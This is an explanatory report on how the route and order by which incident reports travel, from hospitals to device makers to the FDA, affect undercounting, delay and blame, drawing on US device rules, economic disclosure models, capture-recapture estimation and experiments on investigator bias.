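# How the routing and sequencing of incident reports shapes what regulators learn

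## Who hears first: the main reporting routes

Incident reporting means telling a responsible body about events in which a product or system did harm, or nearly did. Aviation, nuclear power, medicine and other dangerous industries depend on it because testing before sale does not find every fault. Regulators are almost never present when something goes wrong. When a nurse sees a pump stop or a driver feels the brakes fail, the regulator learns of it only if someone reports it.

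People usually report a problem to a business first, so much of what the regulator learns depends on what that business does next. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite a European Commission poll of consumers who had had trouble with a product. These consumers told the retailer or service provider 81% of the time, the manufacturer 26% of the time and a government agency 10% of the time.

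In this report, an incident is an event in which a product or system caused harm or breached a limit set to prevent harm. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Usage varies, and Wei and Heim count near misses as incidents. In medicine, an adverse event is harm that occurs with a drug or device, whether or not the product caused it. Near misses are far more common than serious harm. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported events did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm.

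The reporting chain is the sequence of parties who pass on news of an incident before it reaches a regulator. Any of them can drop the report, delay it or reword it. Under-reporting is the share of reportable incidents that never reach the regulator, and notification delay is the time between one party learning of an incident and telling the next. Framing is the choice of category, cause and wording that influences how a reader judges the incident. Two accurate reports can frame the same incident differently. For example, one might say "the pump stopped without warning" and another "the nurse had not changed the battery".

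### Routing, sequencing and four designs

Routing determines who receives an incident report, and sequencing determines the order in which recipients get it and the time between them. Lawmakers can change either one alone, by shortening the maker's deadline without changing the route, or by adding a recipient without changing any deadline. People often conflate the two because a rule that sends reports to the maker usually also makes the regulator wait.

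Existing systems follow four main routes. In the table, "witness" means the person or body that saw the incident, which may be a patient, a pilot or a hospital.

| Route | Path of the news | Whose account the regulator reads | A real system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker-first reporting | Witness to maker, then maker to regulator | The maker's | US hospitals' reports of serious injuries from medical devices |
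| Direct reporting | Witness to regulator | The witness's | MedWatch, through which patients and clinicians can report to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) |
| Parallel reporting | Witness to maker and to regulator, separately | The witness's, and often the maker's as well | US hospitals' reports of deaths from medical devices |
| Neutral intermediary | Witness to a body that neither makes the product nor punishes the reporter, then on to the regulator | The witness's, without identifying details | The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which the space agency NASA runs for the US aviation regulator |

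Maker-first reporting also occurs outside medicine. Security researchers commonly tell a software vendor about a flaw before they tell anyone else. The EU's AI Act makes the companies that provide AI systems responsible for reporting serious incidents. Wei and Heim describe a 2023 Chinese rule that requires providers of generative AI to open a channel for users' complaints and to report illegal content to the government.

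With parallel reporting, the regulator may receive the same event twice, but the second account often adds information. Wei and Heim cite a study estimating that 91% of collisions between aircraft and wildlife reached the US aviation regulator's reporting systems. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of all the reports in the database and filled in missing details on another 7% that others had already filed.

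The argument for a neutral intermediary is that people fear reporting their mistakes to an agency that can punish them. A pilot, for example, may more easily trust a body that can't fine pilots. Wei and Heim add that regulators may prefer not to solicit reports if a rising count would reflect badly on them.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, divides AI incident reporting into mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting. These categories do not correspond to the four routes. For example, a legislature can require a hospital to report to either the maker or the regulator.

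### What a regulator can get wrong

The route a report takes can affect how soon a regulator learns of an incident, and can mislead it about how many incidents there are, how severe they are and what caused them.

Incident counts fall short wherever someone in the reporting chain can decide not to pass an event on. Delays add up because each party has its own deadline and may use all of it. The recorded severity depends on who fills in the form. The FDA sorts device reports into deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions. According to its page *Medical Device Reporting (MDR)*, an event belongs in the death category only if the reporter, who may be the manufacturer, believes that the device was or may have been a factor in the death. A report can therefore mention a patient's death in its text and still be filed under another category.

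The regulator is probably most vulnerable to errors in a report's account of the cause. It can check a date against a hospital record, but it cannot easily check an engineer's finding about a device it has never examined.

These problems persist even when a regulator receives many reports. The FDA receives over two million device reports a year, but warns that nobody can determine the incidence, prevalence or cause of an event from them alone. It cites under-reporting, inaccurate reports, lack of proof that the device caused the event, and lack of data on how often people use each device. The last problem would remain under any reporting route, because even a complete count of failures cannot give a failure rate without data on use.

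The four routes also involve tradeoffs. A nurse who reports a stopped pump directly to the regulator gets the news there quickly and unedited by any company. But the nurse has not opened the pump and may be wrong about why it stopped.

### A death and an injury under the US device rules

American hospitals must report incidents involving the same kind of pump by one of two routes, depending on how badly the patient was harmed. The FDA began requiring reports from manufacturers in 1984. Congress extended the requirement to hospitals in 1990 to correct weaknesses in that system, according to the FDA's final rule, *Medical Devices; Medical Device User Facility and Manufacturer Reporting, Certification and Registration* (1995).

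Congress set these routes for medical devices in the U.S. Code's *Records and reports on devices*. A hospital that learns that a device may have contributed to a patient's death must tell both the FDA and the manufacturer. If the device may have contributed to a serious injury instead, the hospital must tell the manufacturer, or the FDA if it does not know who the manufacturer is. A serious injury is one that threatens life, does permanent damage or needs treatment to prevent permanent damage. Nursing homes and outpatient facilities have the same duties, but doctors' offices do not.

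The FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* lists deadlines of 10 work days for hospitals and 30 calendar days for manufacturers. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Medical Device Reporting* (2021), work days are Monday to Friday, excluding federal holidays, and the count starts the day after the hospital becomes aware of an incident. The hospital becomes aware when its medical personnel do. Some commenters on the 1995 rule wanted more time, and one suggested starting the count only after the hospital had finished investigating. The FDA refused, reasoning that a hospital only has to report information it already has.

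Suppose a nurse learns on Monday 2 March 2026 that an infusion pump may have contributed to a patient's death. The hospital must report this to the FDA and the manufacturer within ten work days, by Monday 16 March. The manufacturer must then send the FDA its own report within 30 days of hearing. If it hears on 16 March, that second report is due by Wednesday 15 April.

If the patient instead survives with permanent damage, the hospital has until 16 March to tell the manufacturer and does not have to send the FDA an individual report. If the manufacturer hears on that day and takes all the time it is allowed, the FDA learns of the injury on 15 April, 44 days after the nurse did, without anyone having broken a rule.

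| What the nurse learns of on 2 March 2026 | Whom the hospital must tell | Latest date for the FDA to hear | Calendar days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, manufacturer known | FDA and manufacturer | 16 March | 14 |
| Serious injury, manufacturer known | Manufacturer | 15 April | 44 |
| Serious injury, manufacturer unknown | FDA | 16 March | 14 |
| Serious injury that the manufacturer at once judges to need urgent remedial action | Manufacturer | 23 March | 21 |
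| Malfunction without death or injury | Nobody | None, unless the manufacturer finds out | None |

These are outer limits. Hospitals must report deaths as soon as practicable, and many reports of both kinds may well arrive early. Holidays lengthen the limits. A hospital that learns of a serious injury on Thursday 24 December 2026 has until 11 January to tell the manufacturer, and the FDA may then not hear until 10 February, 48 days after the hospital did.

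The third row of the table is odd because the FDA is entitled to hear of a pump injury 30 days sooner when the manufacturer is unknown than when it is known. The hospital has the same deadline in both cases but reports to a different recipient, so routing accounts for the whole gap.

In the fourth row, the route stays the same but the sequence changes. Under the eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, in which circumstances must I submit*, a manufacturer has only 5 work days to report after becoming aware that an event requires remedial action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public. This exception is useful, but it depends on the manufacturer's own staff making that judgement. The other trigger is a written request from the FDA, which the agency can make only if it already knows enough about the problem.

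Malfunctions are the largest category of incident that hospitals don't have to report. If a pump stops while no patient is attached to it, that is a near miss, and the hospital may report it through MedWatch or do nothing. The manufacturer must report any malfunction it learns of that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again, but the hospital, which is best placed to tell the manufacturer, has no obligation to do so.

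Hospitals and manufacturers also don't have to report a death or injury if they have information that would lead a qualified person, such as a physician, nurse, risk manager or biomedical engineer, to reasonably conclude that the device did not cause or contribute to it. They keep their reasoning in a file that FDA staff may inspect. News of a death has to pass this test once, at the hospital, before it reaches the FDA. News of an injury also has to pass it at the manufacturer, which is judging its own product.

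One safeguard bypasses the manufacturer. By 1 January each hospital must send the FDA a summary of the previous year's death and injury reports, which names the manufacturer and device, briefly describes each event and notes where the report was sent. The FDA could in principle compare these summaries with manufacturers' reports to find an injury that a manufacturer heard about and never passed on. But the summaries come too late to be much use as a warning. The injury of 2 March would appear in one due on 1 January 2027, 305 days later.

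### Why tell the maker first, and why worry

The basic case for reporting to the maker first is that the maker can investigate the incident and act on it. It has the design files and test equipment, and it may have heard the same complaint from other hospitals, each of which believes its own case is a fluke. It can also change the product, which neither the hospital nor the FDA can do.

The eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?* requires device manufacturers to investigate each event, evaluate its cause and obtain any information missing from the hospital's report. Hospitals do not have to investigate. One commenter on the 1995 rule warned that the quality of information would fall if manufacturers could not get access to the devices. The FDA agreed that manufacturers should examine a device whenever they have access to it, but said it had no authority to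 make hospitals return one.

These reasons support telling the manufacturer early, but they do much less to justify telling the regulator late. Hospitals already notify both of a death, and importers of foreign devices already notify both of serious injuries. The manufacturer loses nothing when the hospital also reports a death to the FDA. When a commenter in 1995 proposed sending every report to the FDA alone, the agency answered that the statute provided otherwise. It also rejected anonymous reporting directly to the FDA, because both it and the manufacturer might need to go back to the hospital with questions. Neither answer explains why the FDA should not have its own copy of an injury report on day 14. The practical objection would be that the agency, which already receives two million reports a year, would have to read a second, rougher account of every injury. That extra work is a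 real burden to weigh against 30 days of delay.

The main concern is that the manufacturer investigates the cause, decides whether the event is reportable and chooses its category, despite having a stake in the answer. It may face a recall, lawsuits and lost sales if the pump was at fault, but much less if the nurse was. The manufacturer also includes the hospital's information in its own report, with any corrections it thinks necessary, and the hospital has no routine chance to object to them. In 1995 a commenter suggested sending the hospital a copy of the manufacturer's report, but the FDA declined, saying that hospitals lacked the resources and staff to evaluate such reports properly.

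Two provisions reduce the conflict. A report is not necessarily an admission that the device caused the harm, and a manufacturer may expressly deny that it is one. Congress also kept hospitals' reports out of private lawsuits unless the reporter knew that the information was false. Hospitals have an interest of their own, since they can clear a nurse by blaming the pump. Direct reporting would therefore give the FDA an account from a party with a different interest, which has some value when the only other account comes from the manufacturer.

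*Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, November 2026) describes a new study in which researchers found that the FDA had let some companies file "incomplete, inaccurate, and delayed" information. They estimated the resulting undercount at 12,000 adverse events or more.

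## What models of reporting chains predict

When a medical device injures a patient in an American hospital, a report of the injury usually has to go through the hospital and then the manufacturer before it reaches the FDA. Economists and statisticians have built models that apply to such chains, though they built most of them to study investment projects, wildlife or share prices. The models can show how much a regulator would miss even if everyone in the chain passed on reports fairly reliably, and under what conditions a company has reason not to, but they cannot give the rate at which real chains lose reports.

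### Screening in series and in parallel

Sah and Stiglitz studied organisations whose members accept or reject projects and sometimes judge wrongly, in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1985; published in the *American Economic Review* in 1986). In what they call a hierarchy, two bureaus work in series. The lower bureau forwards the projects it accepts, and the organisation adopts only those that the upper bureau also accepts. In a polyarchy, two firms work in parallel, and either can accept a project that the other has rejected.

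If each screen accepts a project with probability p, the hierarchy accepts it with probability p² and the polyarchy with probability p(2 − p). If each screen accepts a good project 80% of the time, the hierarchy accepts it 64% of the time and the polyarchy 96%. For a bad project that each screen accepts 30% of the time, the figures are 9% and 51%. Screening in series therefore accepts fewer bad projects than screening in parallel, but it also rejects more good ones.

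The same arithmetic applies to incident reports. Suppose that a model of infusion pump injures 1,000 patients in a year. Nurses report 50% of these injuries to their hospital, hospitals pass 60% of what they hear to the manufacturer, and the manufacturer passes 90% of what it hears to the regulator:

1,000 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 270

In this example, 73% of incidents never reach the regulator, although nobody in the chain drops more than half of those that reach them. The manufacturer appears to report well, and a regulator that forced it to report everything would learn of only 30 more incidents.

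If patients can also report directly to the regulator, and they report 20% of injuries whether or not the chain does, they add 20% of the 730 injuries that never reached the regulator through the chain. Those 146 reports raise the regulator's total to 416. Without them, nurses would have to report 77% of injuries instead of 50% to reach the same total. The direct channel can add this much despite its low reporting rate because no one filters its reports before they reach the regulator.

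Direct reporting by patients also produces more false alarms. Suppose staff or patients wrongly suspect the pump in another 1,000 injuries. Nurses report 30% of these injuries, hospitals forward 20% of the nurses' reports, and the manufacturer passes on half of what it receives, so 30 reports reach the regulator through the chain. Patients report 10% of the injuries directly, which is 100 reports.

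| What the regulator receives | Chain alone | Chain and direct channel |
|---|---|---|
| Real incidents | 270 | 416 |
| False alarms | 30 | 127 |
| Share that are real | 90% | 77% |

Sah and Stiglitz suggest looking at the cases on which the screens disagree, since the choice of structure affects only those. Here the direct channel adds 146 incidents and 97 false alarms. It is worth having if learning of one incident is worth more than about two-thirds of the cost of checking one false alarm. Serious injuries easily meet that condition, but trivial malfunctions may not.

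These calculations assume that everyone's behaviour stays fixed. When Sah and Stiglitz let the screens choose their own standards, the firms working in parallel became stricter, because nobody would recheck a project they accepted and another firm had already rejected many of the projects they saw. The bureaus in series could be more lenient because each relied on the other. Once screens adjust their standards, parallel screening may no longer accept more good projects than screening in series.

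Something similar could happen with reports. Patients who know that nobody will filter their reports might send only the clearest cases. Nurses might also stop reporting because they assume that the patient will, a problem outside Sah and Stiglitz's model. But the drop in reporting would have to be large to cancel the gain. If patients kept reporting 20% of injuries, the number of injuries reported through the chain would have to fall from 270 to 87 before the regulator heard about fewer injuries than with the chain alone.

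### Estimating what never arrived

A second channel also lets a regulator estimate how many incidents reached neither channel. Statisticians call the method capture-recapture because ecologists use it to count animals. They catch, mark and release some fish, then see what share of the marked fish turns up in a second catch. If the second catch includes a fifth of the marked fish, it probably includes a fifth of all the fish in the lake.

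In the pump example, the chain delivers 270 reports and patients send 200. Because patients report 20% of all injuries, they also report 20% of the 270, so 54 injuries appear on both lists. The regulator doesn't know the 20% in advance, but it can work it out from the overlap, and then the total follows:

270 × 200 / 54 = 1,000

A regulator that knows of 416 injuries from two lists can use the Petersen estimator to infer that another 584 happened. According to *Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size* (2021), the estimator dates from 1896 and assumes that the two lists are independent.

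A regulator cannot estimate the total number of incidents from the count of reports in a single channel. A count of 270 could come from 300 incidents if the chain lost 10% of them, or from 2,700 if it lost 90%. *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield, 2021) describes this as estimating two parameters from one data point. More reports through the same channel do not help, because a rise could mean more incidents or better reporting.

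Two channels yield three counts: 54 injuries on both lists, 216 known only through the chain and 146 known only from patients. Those counts are just enough to estimate the total and the two catch rates, but not to test whether the lists are independent. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues stress that every estimate of this kind rests on an assumption that the data cannot test. They advise against publishing an estimate unless someone can justify it from knowledge of how the lists were made.

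This assumption makes a large difference. In every row of the table below, the true number of injuries is 1,000, the chain delivers 270 and the direct channel delivers 200.

| How the channels are related | On both lists | Injuries the regulator knows of | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 54 | 416 | 1,000 |
| Severe injuries are likelier to reach both | 102 | 368 | 529 |
| Both depend on the same nurse noticing | 108 | 362 | 500 |
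| Some direct reports copy the chain's | 120 | 350 | 450 |
| People who report one way rarely report the other | 20 | 450 | 2,700 |

With 120 injuries in common, the regulator would think it had missed 100 of 450, when it had really missed 650 of 1,000. Copying reduces what the regulator knows while making the system look nearly complete.

A less obvious problem is that both channels depend on the same nurse, so the estimate leaves out any injury in which the nurse didn't notice the pump's role. Suppose nurses notice it in 500 of the 1,000 injuries. The chain still delivers 54% of those 500, and the direct channel 40%. The overlap between the two lists then gives an estimate of only 500 injuries, because the other 500 could not have appeared on either list.

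Differences in severity are easier to handle. Suppose that 200 of the injuries are severe, and that the chain catches 75% of these and the direct channel 60%. For the 800 mild injuries, the rates are 15% and 10%. Pooling all the reports gives an estimate of 529 injuries, but a regulator that records severity can estimate each group separately and get the correct totals, 200 and 800. *Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size* likewise requires independence only among comparable cases.

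Real lists often share a source, which pushes estimates down in both of these examples. According to *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, the doctors who code diagnoses for France's national hospital database are often also responsible for notifying the registers that researchers compare it with. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* points out that in Norway, once the police and the labour inspectorate know of a death at work, the physician who examines the body has probably heard too.

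Maker-first reporting links the two reports especially closely, because the maker bases its report on the hospital's. In *Recapture or Precapture?*, Jones, Hickman and colleagues (2014) call cases that one source passes to another "precaptured" and argue that they contain no information about the size of the population. In their example, records of treatment, arrests and probation in England in 2009–10 included 192,551 drug users. Four statistical models fitted these data perfectly, but their estimates of the true total ranged from 288,000 to 927,000. Analysts following the usual rule for choosing between models would have picked 927,000, which is more than three times the published estimate and which experts considered infeasible.

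American reports of device deaths have this weakness. The FDA gets two accounts of each reported death, but a death that the hospital never connects with the device may be missing from both. Regulators can learn almost nothing about such deaths from the overlap between the two sets of reports. Reports from patients and families would probably make a better second list, since a family can complain about a pump that no nurse suspected. A regulator that is confident its lists are positively linked can still treat the estimate as a minimum. It could conclude even from the misleading figure of 450 that at least 100 injuries were missing.

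### When a firm will report on itself

So far the manufacturer has passed on a fixed 90% of what it hears. In reality it chooses what to pass on, and the choice depends partly on what else the regulator can find out. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, modelled someone who has done harm and can either admit it or keep quiet. Admitting it brings a certain penalty r. Keeping quiet brings a larger penalty s, but only if the authority finds out, which happens with probability p. Someone who cares only about the average cost will report if

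r ≤ p × s

Suppose a manufacturer would pay $1.5 million if it reported a fault and $10 million if the regulator caught it hiding one, and that the regulator's inspections catch 10% of hidden faults. Silence costs $1 million on average, so the manufacturer stays silent. If a direct channel independently exposes 20% of hidden faults, the chance of discovery rises to 1 − 0.9 × 0.8, or 28%, and the average cost of silence rises to $2.8 million, which is more than the cost of reporting.

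| What the regulator has | Chance of discovery | Average cost of silence | Cost of reporting | Manufacturer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections only | 10% | $1.0 million | $1.5 million | Silence |
| Inspections and a direct channel | 28% | $2.8 million | $1.5 million | Report |
| The same, but it overlooks half of what it finds | 14% | $1.4 million | $1.5 million | Silence |
| Its own copy of the hospital's report | Near 100% | Near $10 million | $1.5 million | Report |

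A direct channel can therefore add many more reports to the regulator's total than it carries itself. Suppose the manufacturer used to pass on only 30% of the injuries it heard about, so that the regulator learned of 90 a year. If the threat of exposure raises that share to 90%, the regulator's total rises to 416. Patients supply 146 of the extra 326, and the manufacturer supplies the other 180 because it knows patients might report.

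The last row of the table matches the American rule on deaths. For injuries, the manufacturer knows that the hospital probably hasn't told the FDA.

The regulator can also lower the penalty for reporting. At a 10% chance of discovery, the manufacturer in the example would report if that penalty fell to $1 million. Safe harbour proposals for AI rely on the same logic. Kaplow and Shavell show that setting r equal to p × s leaves deterrence unchanged, because the wrongdoer expects to pay the same either way. It also saves the authority the cost of investigating those who confess. They thought actual discounts for confessing were often too small.

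But the model covers only penalties, and a manufacturer that reports a fault may also have to recall the product. Suppose that a recall costs $5 million however the regulator learns of the fault, and that a safe harbour removes the penalty for reporting. Reporting then costs $5 million, while silence carries a 28% chance of paying $15 million for the penalty and recall, or $4.2 million on average. The manufacturer still says nothing, and would report only if the chance of discovery were at least one in three. Because a safe harbour can't remove the cost of a recall, it may achieve little unless the regulator has another way of finding out about faults.

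Kaplow and Shavell give three reasons why people might stay silent in practice. The discount for reporting may be too small. People may underestimate the risk of being caught, or not realise that they have done anything reportable. And some may know that detection is unlikely in their circumstances. The last reason is the most worrying for a regulator that learns from reports. A manufacturer may expect a pump failure in intensive care to be discovered anyway, because many people saw it, and so report it promptly. If the same type of pump fails in the home of a patient who lives alone, the chance of discovery may be 5%, and the manufacturer may stay silent. The regulator would then hear mostly about incidents it would have discovered anyway, and might conclude that the pump is safe at home.

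Kaplow and Shavell argue that a confession should earn a large reduction in penalty when the police have little evidence and a small one when they already have plenty. A reporting rule could apply the same principle by reducing the penalty only for a maker that reports before the regulator has heard from anyone else. A maker that expected patients to report soon would then have a reason to report first.

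### What silence reveals

In theory, a regulator can learn something even from a company that files nothing. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller of apples in closed boxes, who may say little but may not lie. Buyers know that a box holds up to 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. If the seller says nothing, buyers should assume that the box is empty, because a seller with even three apples would have gained by saying "at least three". Knowing this, the seller discloses the exact number.

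In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reached the same result and suggested that it could apply to a regulated firm trying to influence a regulator. Suppose that makers investigate their pumps and grade them from 0 to 100, where 100 is faultless. A maker with a grade of 100 will publish it. The regulator then knows that silent makers scored less than 100, so a maker with 99 publishes to avoid being mistaken for a worse one, and so on down the scale. Only the worst maker has nothing to gain by publishing, so the regulator can infer its grade even if it stays silent.

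If this worked in practice, a regulator would hardly need to compel anyone to report. For it to work, disclosure must be free, and the regulator must be able to verify what companies disclose and tell when one is holding something back. The last requirement is the hardest to meet in incident reporting, because a maker that files nothing may never have heard of the incident.

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, set out to explain why managers withhold information that would move the share price without affecting future earnings. As Libgober, Michaeli and Wiedman (2023), in *With a Grain of Salt*, present his model, a manager knows the firm's value only with some probability, and a manager who doesn't know it has no way to prove that. Investors who hear nothing must average over two kinds of firm:

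value of a silent firm = (chance it is hiding something × average value of hiding firms) + (chance it knows nothing × average value of all firms)

Firms that know nothing are average as a group, so they raise the average value of silent firms, and bad firms can stay silent without being identified. A manager discloses any value above a threshold and withholds any value below it. The threshold falls as managers become more likely to be informed. The thresholds below assume that all pump grades from 0 to 100 are equally likely.

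| Chance that a maker knows its grade | Grades it withholds |
|---|---|
| 50% | Below 41 |
| 90% | Below 24 |
| 99% | Below 9 |
| 100% | None, except perhaps 0 |

When half the makers know their grades, about 71% of those who stay silent don't know theirs and 29% are hiding a bad one. Even when 99% know, the worst 9% of grades, which a regulator most needs to see, stay hidden because a silent maker could plausibly be ignorant.

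Maker-first reporting creates this ignorance when hospitals report only to the maker, because the regulator can't tell whether a silent maker has heard nothing or is withholding what it heard. Sending the regulator a copy of the hospital's notice removes the doubt, even if the copy gives only the date, the device and the fact that the hospital told the maker. The regulator can then treat the maker's silence as evidence against it. Even if the nurse was wrong about the cause, the notice proves that the maker had something to investigate.

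Some later models suggest, however, that outside information can make companies less forthcoming. Schaefer (2022) added leaks to Dye's model. Leaks make hiding harder, but a firm looks more innocent if it stays silent and nothing leaks, so managers have a stronger incentive to withhold. Even so, less information may stay hidden overall. In the pump example with half the makers informed, suppose 20% of withheld grades leak. The threshold rises from about 41 to 43, so makers try to hide slightly more, but the share of known grades that stays hidden after leaks falls from 41% to 34%.

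In a model by Libgober and colleagues, managers' disclosures depend on whether they decide before or after outside news arrives. The news may be true or pure noise, and investors can't tell which. Managers who must decide before it arrives disclose less than they would if no news were coming, partly because they can count on investors to doubt the news. When managers decide afterwards, relatively bad news encourages them to disclose. This suggests that a regulator may get more from a maker by showing it a hospital's complaint and then asking for a response than by asking first and collecting complaints later.

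Higher penalties might also reduce disclosure, but the result that suggests this probably has little bearing on incident reporting. *Damages and Materiality* (Gietzmann and Ostaszewski, 2024) describes a 2017 result of Dye's in which raising the damages for hiding bad news led firms to disclose less. Investors expected compensation if a firm had deceived them, so they worried less about silent firms and paid more for their shares, which made silence more attractive. A fine doesn't compensate a regulator for missing a dangerous pump, so the regulator has no reason to become less suspicious. In Gietzmann and Ostaszewski's own model, where news arrives at random times between fixed reporting dates, higher damages can instead make managers switch to disclosing everything.

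These models all describe voluntary disclosure by managers who want a high share price. Makers of medical devices have a legal duty to report, and Kaplow and Shavell's condition applies to them as well. Silence does not always indicate bad news. In *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026), uncertainty about a firm's disclosure costs can lead firms to disclose bad news systematically. A regulator that treated every silent company as the worst case would wrongly accuse many that had nothing to report.

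### A regulator with too much to read

Most of these models assume that the regulator reads and understands every report it receives. For an agency that receives as many reports as the FDA, this assumption is as doubtful as the assumption of independence.

In Milgrom's model, a salesman whose buyer can take in only some of his facts reports the most favourable ones. If a maker has ten test results and the regulator will read three, the maker reports the best three. A sensible regulator assumes that the other seven are no better than the worst of those three, but it can't tell how much worse they are. It may therefore miss a serious fault even though the maker has told no lies. In *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing* (2026), the firm is uncertain too, because it doesn't fully know how readers will process what it discloses.

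Limited time to investigate can also undo the gains from a second channel. Suppose the regulator in the pump example can investigate 300 events a year. The chain alone reports 300 events, of which 270 are real incidents. Adding the direct channel raises the total to 543 different events, and if the regulator picks 300 of them at random, it will find only about 230 real incidents. It would find more by investigating the chain's reports first, since 90% of those are real, compared with 60% of the events that only patients report. But then it would have no time left for the incidents the chain missed, which the direct channel was opened to find.

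Capture-recapture also requires staff to read reports carefully enough to recognise when a patient's complaint and a manufacturer's report describe the same injury. If they miss half of the 54 matches, the estimate doubles to 2,000. If they match perfectly but cannot tell real incidents from false alarms, they will have 300 events on each list and 57 in common, which gives an estimate of 1,579. Hospitals could make matching much easier by putting the same reference number on the reports they send to the manufacturer and to the regulator. But the number would cover only reports that began at the hospital, and patients' reports, which are more useful for the estimate, would still need matching by hand.

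## Experiments on first accounts and on willingness to report

The models above assume that a regulator draws sensible conclusions from what it reads and that nurses and doctors report a fixed share of incidents. Researchers have tested both assumptions. Psychologists have given people an early account of an accident and measured how it affected the way they interpreted later evidence. Medical researchers have trained randomly chosen groups of doctors and counted the reports they sent to the authorities.

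### Explanations that outlast their correction

Johnson and Seifert write in *Memory and Discredited Information* that people often keep using information after learning that it is wrong. Psychologists usually study this effect with a method that the two used in 1994. Participants read a series of messages about an event such as a warehouse fire. One group reads early on that carelessly stored flammable liquids caused the fire, and later that they did not. For comparison, a second group reads about the liquids without the correction, and a third never reads about them. Everyone then answers questions that require inferences about the fire. Those who read the correction still tend to draw on the liquids in their answers.

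People seem to keep relying on withdrawn information when it explains something. In another experiment, Johnson and Seifert found that participants kept using a discredited detail if it had helped explain the event, but not if the story had only mentioned it in passing. If they do so because the correction leaves the event unexplained, a correction should work better when it offers another cause. Suppose a manufacturer's report blames a nurse for not changing a pump's battery. "The battery was new" would then be a weaker correction than "the battery was new, and a cracked circuit board cut the power".

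The effect occurs even when people remember the correction well, according to *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010). Participants in that study who read a detailed warning about it relied less on the outdated information, but still relied on it somewhat. Connor Desai (2018), in *(Dis) continuing the continued influence effect of misinformation*, also describes misinformation still affecting people's judgements of cause after an unambiguous correction.

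Participants in these experiments read invented stories and can't check anything, whereas a regulator can ask to see the equipment involved. It can also be reasonable to keep believing a withdrawn explanation. For example, if a manufacturer first admits that its pump failed and later takes this back, the regulator has good reason to doubt the correction. Finally, regulators more often have to choose between two accounts that nobody has withdrawn, which this method does not test.

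### Background information and blame

Workplace accidents come closer to that situation, because investigators often have to decide between a worker's mistake and a faulty machine. They usually know something about both before they start. In a survey reported in *Investigating Industrial Investigators* (MacLean, 2010), 86% of investigators said the best person to investigate an accident is someone who already has some knowledge of the people, equipment or job involved.

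MacLean then tested how such knowledge affects conclusions in one experiment with 153 students and another with 39 professional investigators. Each participant read two safety reports, one about a truck tyre and one about the worker who handled it. Some read that the worker had a history of unsafe behaviour and that the tyre's record was unremarkable. The others read the reverse. As a warm-up, each participant explained how the worker or tyre described as unsafe could have caused an accident.

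In the main exercise, a tyre exploded while the worker was inflating it, injuring a bystander. Participants divided 100% of the cause among the worker, the tyre and other factors. Students who had read about an unsafe worker assigned 61% to the worker and 27% to the tyre. Those who had read about an unsafe tyre assigned 36% to the worker and 55% to the tyre, although both groups had the same summary of the accident.

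MacLean considered the safety reports irrelevant to the accident, which is debatable because a tyre with a bad record is presumably more likely to burst. The students' later ratings are better evidence of bias. Every student received two more pieces of evidence, one pointing mainly to the worker and the other mainly to the tyre. On average, students on both sides rated both pieces as mildly supporting what they already thought.

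The professionals did somewhat better. Before they saw the further evidence, those who had read about an unsafe worker blamed the worker more than the tyre, while those who had read about an unsafe tyre blamed the two about equally. MacLean found no significant difference between the groups after they had seen the evidence. This suggests that investigators can partly recover from a slanted first account if they later receive evidence that points both ways, but a regulator may never receive such evidence under maker-first reporting.

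By the end, the professionals as a whole assigned 51% of the cause to the worker and 28% to the tyre, even though MacLean had chosen evidence that implicated both about equally. *Measuring base-rate bias error in workplace safety investigators* (MacLean and Dror, 2023) combined results from several studies and found that professionals were more inclined than students to blame a person. The professionals were also wrongly confident that they were objective.

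This tendency matters for routing because it favours manufacturers. When a patient is harmed, investigators already tend to blame the nurse rather than the pump. If the regulator reads only the manufacturer's account, the manufacturer's interest and the investigator's habit may both bias the investigation towards blaming the nurse.

The source of a suggestion can affect whether investigators choose it. *Cognitive Bias in OHS Investigation* (MacLean and Boparai, 2024), an article in the trade magazine OHS, reports an experiment with 40 investigators at a safety agency. MacLean and Boparai described a fatal boat sinking and asked the investigators to choose between two equally useful next steps, one suggested by an officer with a background in public safety and the other by an officer with a background in industry. They swapped the suggestions for half the investigators, so that only the source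 could explain a consistent preference for one officer's suggestions. The source did affect the choices, but not in the way MacLean and Boparai had predicted. Only three investigators with an industry background took part, too few to analyse.

In the tyre experiments, every participant read about either an unsafe worker or an unsafe tyre, so MacLean could not measure how far each report moved people from a neutral starting point. The professional groups were also small, with 6 to 12 people in each combination of background and training. *Investigating industrial investigators* (MacLean, Brimacombe and Lindsay, 2013) is a later peer-reviewed article on the same subject.

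### Attempts to reduce the bias

The training in the tyre experiments was a short slide show about tunnel vision, the habit of looking for evidence that fits a favoured explanation and neglecting the rest. After seeing all the evidence, trained students who had read about an unsafe worker no longer blamed the worker significantly more than the tyre. But trained students who had read about an unsafe tyre overcorrected and blamed the worker more.

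MacLean suggests that the students adjusted for the bias from the safety report, which they had noticed, but not for their general tendency to blame people. The 16 trained professionals did not significantly favour either cause, and they assigned more of the blame to other factors than untrained professionals did (33% against 19%). Training did not significantly increase the number of possible causes that students or professionals thought of.

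In *Investigating Workplace Investigators*, MacLean and Schael tested a more specific remedy, sorting facts from opinions before judging a witness statement. Professionals and students read slanted background information and then a statement that mixed facts with opinions. Some sorted the two before judging the statement, and others afterwards. Those who sorted first mistook fewer opinions for facts but reached much the same conclusions about the cause. A reporting form that separates observations from opinions may therefore make reports clearer without changing how regulators judge them.

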